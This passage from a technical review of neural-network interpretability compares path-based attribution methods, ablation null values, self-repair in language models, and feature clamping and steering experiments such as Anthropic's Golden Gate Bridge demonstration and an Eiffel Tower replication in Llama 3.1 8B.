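To measure faithfulness, Miglani and colleagues zeroed pixels in steps of 10%, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and took the area between the two output curves. An uninformative ranking scores 0. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the credits over ten small random changes to the image, so lower is better. The unsaturated part of the path did best on both measures in all three networks, and the saturated part did worst. Zeroing pixels itself distorts predictions, as the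 previous section showed, but all three rankings were subject to the same distortion. Dropping the saturated part gave a moderate practical gain, raising faithfulness by 11% to 17% over the full path. They recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total, which takes almost no extra computation because the calculation already produces both.

### What a dimmed photograph can show

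*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) takes this idea further and concentrates on the part of the path where the logit changes fastest. In one of its examples, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives an excellent explanation, judging by eye, but a photograph at 2% brightness is almost black. The best-scoring gradients therefore come from the images least like those the network normally processes, and their good scores do not guarantee that the network recognises an ordinary photograph in the same way.

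Sundararajan and colleagues knew that scaled-down inputs might not resemble the training data. For photographs, they pointed out that the training set presumably contains some dark ones. This does not help with molecules, because no atom is 40% carbon. They speculated that the method works anyway because the ReLUs switch on at different points as the input grows, so the path passes through most of the events that contribute to the prediction. This is plausible, but the path will also pass through some events that never occur with real inputs.

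The flat part of the curve is ambiguous too. A classifier that has learned to recognise cameras in any light should respond in much the same way at 30% and at 100% brightness. Its curve would then be flat because of this learned tolerance, not because the camera features had reached the limit of their effect. The curve also can't isolate a feature, because fading in a photograph strengthens everything in it at once. Two features that are each sufficient for the label can produce the same curve as a single feature that has reached its limit. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to change one feature at a time, for instance by amplifying it inside the network.

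The experiment mainly shows that a small gradient at the real input is not evidence that the network ignores a feature. Occasionally the credits also lead to a positive finding that a researcher can confirm in another way. In one molecule network, several carbon atoms received exactly the same credit, 0.0043, even though they were bonded to different atoms. Because the network had only one convolution layer, it could not fully combine information about an atom with information about its neighbours, so it treated these carbons identically.

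### Other routes to the same photograph

Later methods mostly keep the two end points and change the path between them. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that fading introduces an object's outline and its finest texture at the same rate, and that networks react erratically to fine texture. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and black into components, then add the largest components first. They scored each method by how much the model's confidence differed between adding the top-ranked pixels and removing them. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, the straight path scored 0.159, a path from blurred to sharp scored 0.312, and theirs scored 0.342.

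Two of the competing methods bear on the objection that dimmed images are unusual. They route the path through the internal space of a generative model, which should keep the intermediate images realistic. On the same test they scored 0.150 and 0.160, about the same as plain fading. Realism may matter less than expected, but the test may also miss its benefit because the test itself relies on altered images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path does not guarantee faithful credits, and that the straight path has no such guarantee either.

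Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, want to stop large positive and negative credits from cancelling. They require that

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|,

where Aᵢ is the credit of input i, and they look for paths that avoid steep regions of the network's output as far as possible. Such a path can brighten a black pixel and darken it again, so it can give credit to a pixel that is black at both ends. In one example, it highlighted black jets that the straight path had missed.

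Their theorem says that, under mild conditions, credits meet this requirement exactly when the path is the shortest one by their measure of distance. This cannot be right as stated, because for F = x₁ − x₂ between (0, 0) and (3, 1), every path gives credits of 3 and −1, whose sizes add up to 4 while the output changes by 2. Here x₂ lowers the output, as the suppressing patches did in the experiments of Hesse and colleagues, and a good explanation should include that effect.

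The approximate version that Salek and Enguehard use for photographs did better than the straight path on 100 images. It scored 0.27 on a summary measure of how much masking the top-ranked pixels lowered the class probability, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients, which uses the straight path, and 0.16 for a random ranking. Multiplying the plain gradient by the pixel value also scored 0.21, so integrating along the straight path did not improve on it in this test. Salek and Enguehard give no confidence intervals. Their approximate version took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second.

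Researchers also disagree about which part of the path should count most. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the credits over many baselines drawn from the path itself. A baseline at α = 0.3 leaves out everything before that point, so each gradient's weight is the share of baselines that lie before it, and the weights can only grow towards the full photograph. This favours more natural images, but also the saturated stretch that Split IG discards. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tracks the model's expected response over a distribution of inputs, rather than following single images, as the information about each feature gradually increases. For now, it seems fair to conclude, as the mathematical survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) does, that path methods reduce the saturation problem but their results still depend on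 the baseline and the path.

The same difficulty arises inside language models. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved the activation of a connection between two components of GPT-2 in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They replaced the line with a path that follows the gradient of the model's output, and report that this improved the faithfulness of the circuits they identified by up to 17.7%. But their formula still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so the credits are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

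### Changing one property at a time

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler vary a property that has a name, such as the colour of an animal's fur, instead of brightness. They use an image-editing model to darken the fur of a light-furred dog in small steps and plot the classifier's output at each step. They tested three cat-or-dog classifiers, one trained on ordinary data, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Both biased classifiers changed their prediction as the fur darkened. The unbiased one still predicted "dog", although its score for "cat" rose. Darkening the background changed none of the predictions.

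They summarise each curve by its average absolute slope, and test it against 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs. Over all the photographs of dark-furred cats, the average was 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. But for the single dog, the unbiased classifier's average was 0.0099, nearly as high as the biased ones' (0.0109 and 0.0110), so the bias would not have been clear from the average slope alone. The significance test did not help much either, because even a background effect of 0.00006 passed it. The average slope also can't be used to detect saturation. If a curve only rises, its average slope depends almost entirely on the total rise, whether the output climbs steadily or levels off after two steps, so the experimenter still has to look at the curve.

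Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with older methods at predicting whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the classifier trained on images in which all the cats were dark, their score was right 84% of the time and integrated gradients 65%. Their score has an advantage in this comparison because they compute it from the classifier's outputs during the same edit.

Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that the editing model sometimes fails, but a person can check the edited pictures and discard the bad ones. In another experiment, they plotted the curve entirely from unedited photographs of toy animals on a turntable. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored the right description highest when the animal stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera.

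## Setting a learned feature to its null value

Fading a photograph weakens everything in it at once. Ablation avoids this by setting a single feature to a null value inside the network.

If the feature is a single unit, the experimenter simply overwrites one number. If it is a direction d of length 1, the experimenter removes the part of the activation vector x that lies along it:

x ← x − (d · x) d.

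For an SAE feature, the experimenter subtracts what the feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction of x:

x ← x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

To use a null value v other than zero, the experimenter adds (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ instead.

The formulas for a direction and for an SAE feature can remove different amounts even when the direction is the same. Suppose two features lie on neighbouring directions of the pentagon from the first section, and both have a value of 1. Because of interference, projecting x onto the first direction gives 1.31, so removing that direction also removes 0.31 that comes from the second feature. An SAE that estimates both values correctly subtracts exactly 1. But if its encoder underestimates the first feature at 0.7, 0.3 of that feature remains.

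### Why the reconstruction error stays in place

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector x perfectly, so x equals the reconstruction plus an error ε. Subtracting only the feature's contribution, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, from the original x removes the feature and leaves ε unchanged. If the experimenter instead switches the feature off in the SAE and passes the decoder's output to the later layers, x changes by −fᵢ(x)dᵢ − ε, and the experimenter can't tell which of the two terms caused the effect.

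The error can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Gurnee replaced activations at an early layer with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities more than substituting random vectors at the same distance from the originals. A later study it also cites found the errors less alarming when compared with more realistic disturbances. Even so, an ordinary error could easily outweigh the effect of one feature.

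The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) for subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Ablating the circuit's error terms destroyed its performance, and restoring a narrow group of SAE features in later layers fully repaired the damage. The errors therefore seem to have contained information that the network uses to compute those later features. This limits what a failed ablation can show, because the information the experimenter meant to remove may still be in the error term ε.

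### Zero, the average, or something else

The main worry about null values is that changing activations directly may break the correlations between them and produce a state that no input could produce. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) raised this worry in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They intervened on the features of an autoencoder instead, because they expected this to preserve the correlations, but an experimenter using this method still has to choose a value for the feature.

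Consider a feature that is 0.6 on half of the inputs and 1.0 on the other half. Its mean is 0.8. The network never receives a 0 from it, so zeroing the feature removes the difference between the two kinds of input and also pushes the feature far below its usual range. Setting it to 0.8 removes only the difference. The average squared change in the feature separates the two effects:

average of (f − v)² = variance + (mean − v)² = 0.04 + (0.8 − v)².

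With v = 0.8 this is 0.04, and with v = 0 it is 0.68, of which 0.64 comes from the shift in level. Copying the value from a random input gives 0.08, because half the time the copied value is wrong by 0.4.

Zeroing can even strengthen the signal that it is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every null value on a scale where +1 is the feature's value on the input being tested, −1 is its value on a contrasting input, and 0 is the midpoint:

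λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the contrasting value minus the original one. For an input with a feature value of 1.0, zeroing the feature is a dose of −4, which goes far past the contrasting value. For an input with a value of 0.6, it is a dose of +4. If 1.0 stands for "true" and 0.6 for "false", zeroing makes every statement look strongly false, even those that were already false.

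The mean can also be misleading, because it is not necessarily a neutral value for the next layer. Suppose the next unit computes 10 × ReLU(f − 0.9), which outputs 0 for one kind of input and 1 for the other. Setting f to its mean of 0.8 leaves the unit off, as zero does, and the average squared error in its output is 0.5. Setting f to 0.95 produces an output of 0.5 and halves the error to 0.25, even though this constant provides no information about the input.

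Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore propose to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(X, a) and M(X),

where M(X) is the model's normal output and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or confuses it with a combination it never met in training. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes everything the component knew about it. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. No random replacement can beat the best constant on average, because its average loss is an average over constants.

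They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct completion is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, and 17.7% of the loss under resampling (copying the value from another random input). By this measure, almost nine tenths of the typical effect of zeroing a component was spoofing. The optimal constant also ranked components most similarly to a more careful method, which copies activations from a prompt that differs only in its names. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

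However, replacing a component with the best constant can miss one that the model needs for the task. If the component gives the same output on every prompt of the task, the best constant is that output, and the measured importance is zero. Mean ablation has the same limitation. Zeroing can detect such a component, but the experimenter doesn't know how much of the damage is spoofing. The choice therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants to measure the information in a feature's variation or its whole contribution.

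### How much the choice matters in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, gave another reason to question zero as the default: most of the attention neurons they examined had activations centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two separate peaks. They proposed "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value. To compare the methods, they ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in two language models that predict the next word (OPT and Mistral), one that fills in masked words (RoBERTa), and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the percentage accuracy with half of the attention neurons ablated.

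| Null value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Value from a random input | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 39.3 | 16.1–24.8 |

The advantage of the most common value over zero is clearest in Mistral, at 3.3 percentage points. In OPT it is 2.8 points, about the same as the variation between runs with different random neurons. But with 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, zero (11.2%) did better than the most common value (6.4%). With half of the neurons ablated, resampling did by far the most damage, whereas in Li and Janson's experiment it typically did less damage than zeroing. This may be partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens,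 generated text or random pixels, whereas Li and Janson took theirs from other prompts for the same task.

The choice of null value can determine the conclusion about an individual component. The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search for the attention head behind an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B. Setting one head to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but setting the same head to its mean raised the activation by 7%. The disagreement recurred in three SAEs trained with different random seeds, though the tests covered only one model and one layer.

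Zero is easier to justify for SAE features than for heads, because most SAE features are inactive on most inputs. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with an average of 5 when active, its overall mean is 0.05, so mean ablation is almost the same as zeroing. Zeroing a feature may still produce a combination that the network never normally encounters, such as a picture where "snout" and "fur" are active but "dog" is not.

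Experimenters can check whether zeroing a feature distorts their results by instead replacing its value with one drawn from the feature's own distribution, either at every token or only where the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used both versions because the ranking of SAE features by importance was unstable, and zeroing was a possible cause. In GPT-2, only 4.0% of the 50 top-ranked features were reproducible even with resampling at every token. The share rose to 77.5% once the SAE no longer had to reconstruct the direction in which the activations varied most, so the instability came mainly from the SAE's training, not from the null value.

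### Removing a feature and doubling it

Zeroing an SAE feature and doubling it are changes of equal size in opposite directions, x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ and x + fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Jack Lindsey compared them in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled inputs on which it was active, multiplied its activation by 0 or 2, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. Zeroing had a significantly larger effect on performance than doubling, as Giglemiani and colleagues summarise it, and dampening a feature changed the output distribution almost as much as removing it. Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes in this collection like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

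Lindsey's result suggests that the response has begun to level off at the feature's ordinary strength, so that later layers lose a lot when the feature disappears but gain little when it is strengthened. If the loss changed linearly with the feature's value, doubling would have lowered it by as much as ablation raised it. If the ordinary value were at the bottom of a symmetrical valley, both changes would have raised the loss equally. The dampening result suggests that later layers need more than a trace of the feature, since otherwise a weakened version would do nearly as well as the original. The ordinary value may lie just above the point where the response starts to fall.

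But removing a feature can have a larger effect than doubling it for reasons other than how later layers use the feature. Transformers rescale the residual stream before most of their computations, which weakens the effect of doubling a large component. For example, if a vector has a component of 1 along the feature and 2 at right angles to it, rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the feature's component 0.45. Removing the feature lowers this by 0.45, whereas doubling it before rescaling raises it by only 0.26. The loss can also create an asymmetry, because it can hardly fall further once the model is confident in the correct token but can rise without limit. Measuring the logits before and after the final rescaling, at several feature strengths, would help separate these explanations.

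In practice, ablating a feature is a more sensitive test than doubling it, and a feature that has little effect when doubled may still matter when removed.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

If ablating a feature has no effect, that does not prove the feature is irrelevant. The simplest reason is redundancy. In the function min(1, x₁ + x₂), for example, when both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. SAEs can also introduce redundancy. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a LessWrong post, describes pairs of features that have similar effects on later layers but are never active on the same token. For example, two features may both indicate that a word starts with "s", but each for different words. Ablating the first does not affect the words covered by the second, so averaging over all words that start with "s" could make the first look unimportant.

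Later layers can also compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit through the residual stream, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the later layers can react to the ablation. The difference between the two changes is the self-repair:

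self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays, and ablated its layers one at a time by substituting activations from 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because breaking a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than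 before. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token also lowered it less.

The compensation was most predictable when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers who first described backup heads suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, caused them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

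They also constructed two toy networks in which ablating a component x (setting it to zero) doesn't change the output, for opposite reasons. Both networks compute y = x + f(x, u), where x normally copies the input u. In the first, f = −x cancels x completely, so the output is always 0 and x never affects it. In the second, f is 0 as long as x works and supplies u when x fails, so x produces the whole output in normal operation.

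### What does the repairing

Rushing and Nanda tested individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They used resampling to ablate each head in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, across a million tokens. They found that later components partly repaired the loss of many heads, by an amount that varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

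Some of the repair involves no backup component at all. LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else reacts, the change in the correct logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect.

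If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For a head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value.

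Another part comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. That is the head's net contribution in normal operation, so ablation gives the right answer here, and the direct effect of 1 exaggerates the head's importance. An experimenter who expected the logit to fall by 1 might wrongly conclude that the network repaired 0.7 of the damage. Ablation is misleading, however, when the head has a backup that is inactive until the head fails.

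Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly opposition of this kind. They used four language models from different families, which had to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, swapping one or two neurons to their values from the opposite statement removed more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed these neurons in steps and measured how much later directions contributed to the verdict. If a backup switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, whereas a standing opposition should give a straight line:

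contribution = constant + γλ,

where λ is the dose defined earlier and γ is negative for a direction that works against the neurons. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that much apparent repair exists before any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also supports this, reporting corrections between layers on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose directions connected with words such as "true" and "false". Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This need not contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite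 doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

Most of this evidence concerns heads, layers and neurons. McGrath and colleagues left open whether networks also restore missing features. Since later layers read SAE features from the same residual stream, an experimenter should allow for the possibility that they do.

### Ablating features together

The obvious remedy is to remove a feature together with whatever might replace it. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name in the task with Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

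For two components, the part of the joint effect that single ablations miss is

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

Testing every pair is impractical for a large dictionary, since 16,000 SAE features form about 128 million pairs. Gong and colleagues start instead from a set S that the researcher already considers important. They ablate each other component twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and rank the components by how much their effect grows:

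score(u) = effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present.

A component gets a low score if it is important in both conditions or irrelevant in both. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the undamaged network. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method had not simply found heads that matter in any damaged network. The top of the ranking was less accurate, with an average precision of 0.557 (1 would mean that the eight backups filled the first eight places). The damaged model also relied on the backups, since its lead for the right name fell sharply when Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the heads they had identified at their original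 outputs.

Researchers can apply joint ablation directly to SAE features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), removing a small number of features and error terms could eliminate a model's performance on a task. The paper's SHIFT method removes all the features that a person judges irrelevant to a classifier's task, which improved the classifier's generalisation. A joint effect shows that the network needs something in the set, but doesn't show which member it normally uses. Removing a larger set also does more unspecific damage, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of removing an equally disruptive set of other features.

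## Pushing a feature to and beyond its maximum

Amplifying a feature tests whether its supposed effect grows, while ablating it shows what the network loses without it. Most amplification experiments use language models, because they keep generating text while a feature is amplified, and researchers can check that text for the concept the feature is thought to represent.

### Clamping and steering

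To clamp feature i at a value c, the experimenter uses the same formula as for setting it to a null value, except that c is now large:

x ← x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ.

Steering adds the same amount of a direction d whatever the feature's current value:

x ← x + αd.

Suppose a feature has a value of 0 at one token and 4 at another. Clamping it at 10 adds 10 at the first token and 6 at the second, while steering with α = 10 adds 10 at both, giving 10 and 14. The difference matters when a model generates text, because its output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written about the concept, the feature becomes active without intervention. Steering adds to that activation, whereas clamping holds it at c. But steering needs only a direction, which doesn't have to come from an SAE. It can be the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, for example.

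If a feature is clamped to c, running the SAE on the new activation may not give exactly c, because a feature's encoder and decoder directions usually differ somewhat. Some researchers also clamp features to negative values. An SAE with a ReLU never produces a negative feature value, so even a small one is outside the feature's ordinary range.

Researchers can state the strength of an intervention as a multiple of the feature's largest observed activation, which relates it to the feature's ordinary range, although the maximum depends on how much text they searched. They can also state it as a fraction of the length (norm) of the activation vector, which relates it to everything else the vector encodes. If they report only a coefficient, readers also need the length of d and the scale of the activations to interpret it. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues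 (2024) rescaled the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. They also defined a feature's activation as fᵢ times the length of its decoder vector, since an SAE could otherwise make fᵢ smaller and the vector longer without changing their product.

### Why the response must level off

The rescaling of the residual stream, which weakens the effect of doubling a feature, also limits how much stronger amplification can do. In a simplified form without learned weights, the rescaling is

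N(z) = √n × z / |z|,

where n is the number of dimensions and |z| is the length of z. A layer then computes an update g from the rescaled vector and adds it to the stream, turning z into z + g(N(z)).

Suppose the original activation x has length 10 and d is a unit vector perpendicular to x. Steering by adding αd gives a vector of length √(100 + α²), whose cosine with x is 10/√(100 + α²).

| α | Length of x + αd | Cosine with x | Cosine with d |
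|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

At α = 50, the later layers receive a vector that points almost entirely along d, so doubling α changes the rescaled vector very little. As α grows further, N(x + αd) approaches √n × d, so the update approaches a constant c = g(√n × d), and the layer turns x + αd into x + αd + c. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mention this limit in a footnote to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They first tried to explore activation space along straight lines, but at the far ends the layers approached f(x) = x + c in models that normalise the residual update, so they switched to circles, which keep the length constant.

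The original activation x remains in the stream, but the layers hardly respond to it. The final rescaling before the logits also shrinks its contribution. If x gives one word a lead of 5 logits over another, that lead shrinks to about 1 logit at α = 50, ignoring whatever the layers in between add.

The same argument may explain why strongly steered models repeat themselves. If the experimenter adds the same large vector at every position, the rescaled vectors become nearly identical. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values computed from these vectors, so when the values are nearly identical, the output barely depends on the weights. The model therefore makes nearly the same prediction at each step, whatever it has just written.

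This kind of saturation can occur even if the network has learned nothing about d, because a random direction would also dominate the rescaled vector if α were large enough. A flat response at extreme strength therefore comes from the architecture, and only the part of the curve before the plateau can provide evidence about the feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues made the method widely known by amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, one of which responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge. This feature also activated on descriptions of the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

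When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its observed maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. When asked how to reach a nearby grocery store, the model normally suggested walking, but it suggested walking across a bridge when a "transit infrastructure" feature was clamped at 5 times its maximum. Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and its *golden gate claude* reports that the model's replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge.

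These results tested the labels because the researchers had chosen the labels by looking only at inputs that activated the features, then amplified the features in contexts where they were inactive. If the labels had been wrong, the effects could easily have been unrelated to bridges.

However, a direction can pass such a test even if no intermediate layer uses it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the added vector αd reaches the final layer, where it raises the logit of every token whose output vector points in a similar direction. For example, a direction that points towards the output vector for "bridge" would put bridges into the text.

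This explanation is less convincing for some other features that Templeton and colleagues amplified. One was active on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on typos in ordinary English. Clamping this feature at a high value made the model predict an error message for code that had no bug. Clamping it at a large negative value made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, and clamping it on other code made the model treat that code as if it performed addition. The later layers had to combine the feature with the particular program in the prompt to produce these effects. Templeton and colleagues warn that one related example, in which the model rewrote the faulty code, was sensitive to the prompt's details.

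*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also criticises the bridge feature's label. It accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but points out that Anthropic's own automatic ratings class the median text where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that the features became less specific at lower activations. They suggest several reasons, including interference between overlapping directions, and argue that the largest activations matter most because they affect behaviour most.

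Both sides can be right, since a feature may have a clear meaning at its peak and a vague one elsewhere. Clamping the feature at 10 times its maximum can't show what it does at ordinary values, because the feature never reaches that level on its own. An experimenter would have to set it to typical values and use a more sensitive measure than whether the model talks about bridges.

### The Eiffel Tower and a narrow useful range

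A later attempt to reproduce the demonstration with an open model shows how the text changes over the whole range of steering strengths. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, and an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15. The feature's largest observed activation was 4.77. The experimenters steered with increasing coefficients on 50 prompts, and a second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency.

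| Strength | Mentions of the tower | Following the instruction, fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None (0) | Almost normal (both close to 2) |
| About half the activation's length | Frequent (about 0.75) | Noticeably worse (about 1.5 and 1.0) |
| High | Fewer again | Both fall to near 0, with output such as "E E E E E" |

The score for mentioning the Eiffel Tower therefore rises and then falls. It falls even though the network's internal response is levelling off, because a model that can no longer form sentences can't write about the tower. An experimenter who tried only a low and a very high strength could conclude that the feature was unrelated to the tower.

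The useful range of α was narrow, and its position depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11.

The best strength overall was about twice the observed maximum, far below the 5 to 10 times used for Claude. For this feature, 5 to 10 times the maximum would be about 24 to 48, and the model almost always produced gibberish above 20. The normalisation argument may explain why. Activations in this model have a length roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 in layer 15. Adding a vector of length 48 at right angles to the original activation would give a result whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.30, compared with 0.89 for an added vector half as long as the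 original.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, setting a feature to 10 times its maximum may have been a much smaller push relative to the activation's length. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, which would reveal the length of the rescaled activations.

On 400 further prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Few answers did well on all three. The harmonic mean of each answer's grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, averaged 0.44, although the harmonic mean of the three averages is about 1.0. An unsteered model did much better, scoring 1.67, when its instructions told it to mention the tower in every answer.

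Clamping produced more mentions of the tower than steering at the same strength, without lowering the other two grades. The experimenters suggest that clamping may counteract later features that suppress the concept, but they did not test this. AxBench, an earlier benchmark of steering methods, had found clamping less effective in Google's Gemma models. Amplifying eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers improved the results only marginally, perhaps because the features were redundant.

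Finlayson and colleagues measured how much an experimenter loses by using the same steering strength everywhere. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese by adding, at layer 16, the difference between its average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. They tested this on 10,000 tokens from English articles. The model's top prediction was Chinese for 59% of them and clearly not Chinese for 17%. The remaining predictions were ambiguous, such as punctuation.

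The best single strength, tuned on 1,000 other tokens, gave 68% and 11%. Choosing the best strength for each token in hindsight gave 79% and 4%. Some failures remained at any strength, mostly where the model was in the middle of an English word. A practical method that adjusts the strength to bring each activation into a stable region near Chinese text achieved 69% and 11% on these articles. On general web text, it reached 78% Chinese predictions, compared with 75% for the best single strength. These measurements show that a feature at the same strength can be too weak at one token and too strong at another.

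### Fragile steering

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results and found that small changes in strength can also change which concept appears. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the 32 layers. Their basic replication worked. Steering a coffee feature in layer 18 with a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about a Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast.

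Other features were less predictable:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Continuation without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
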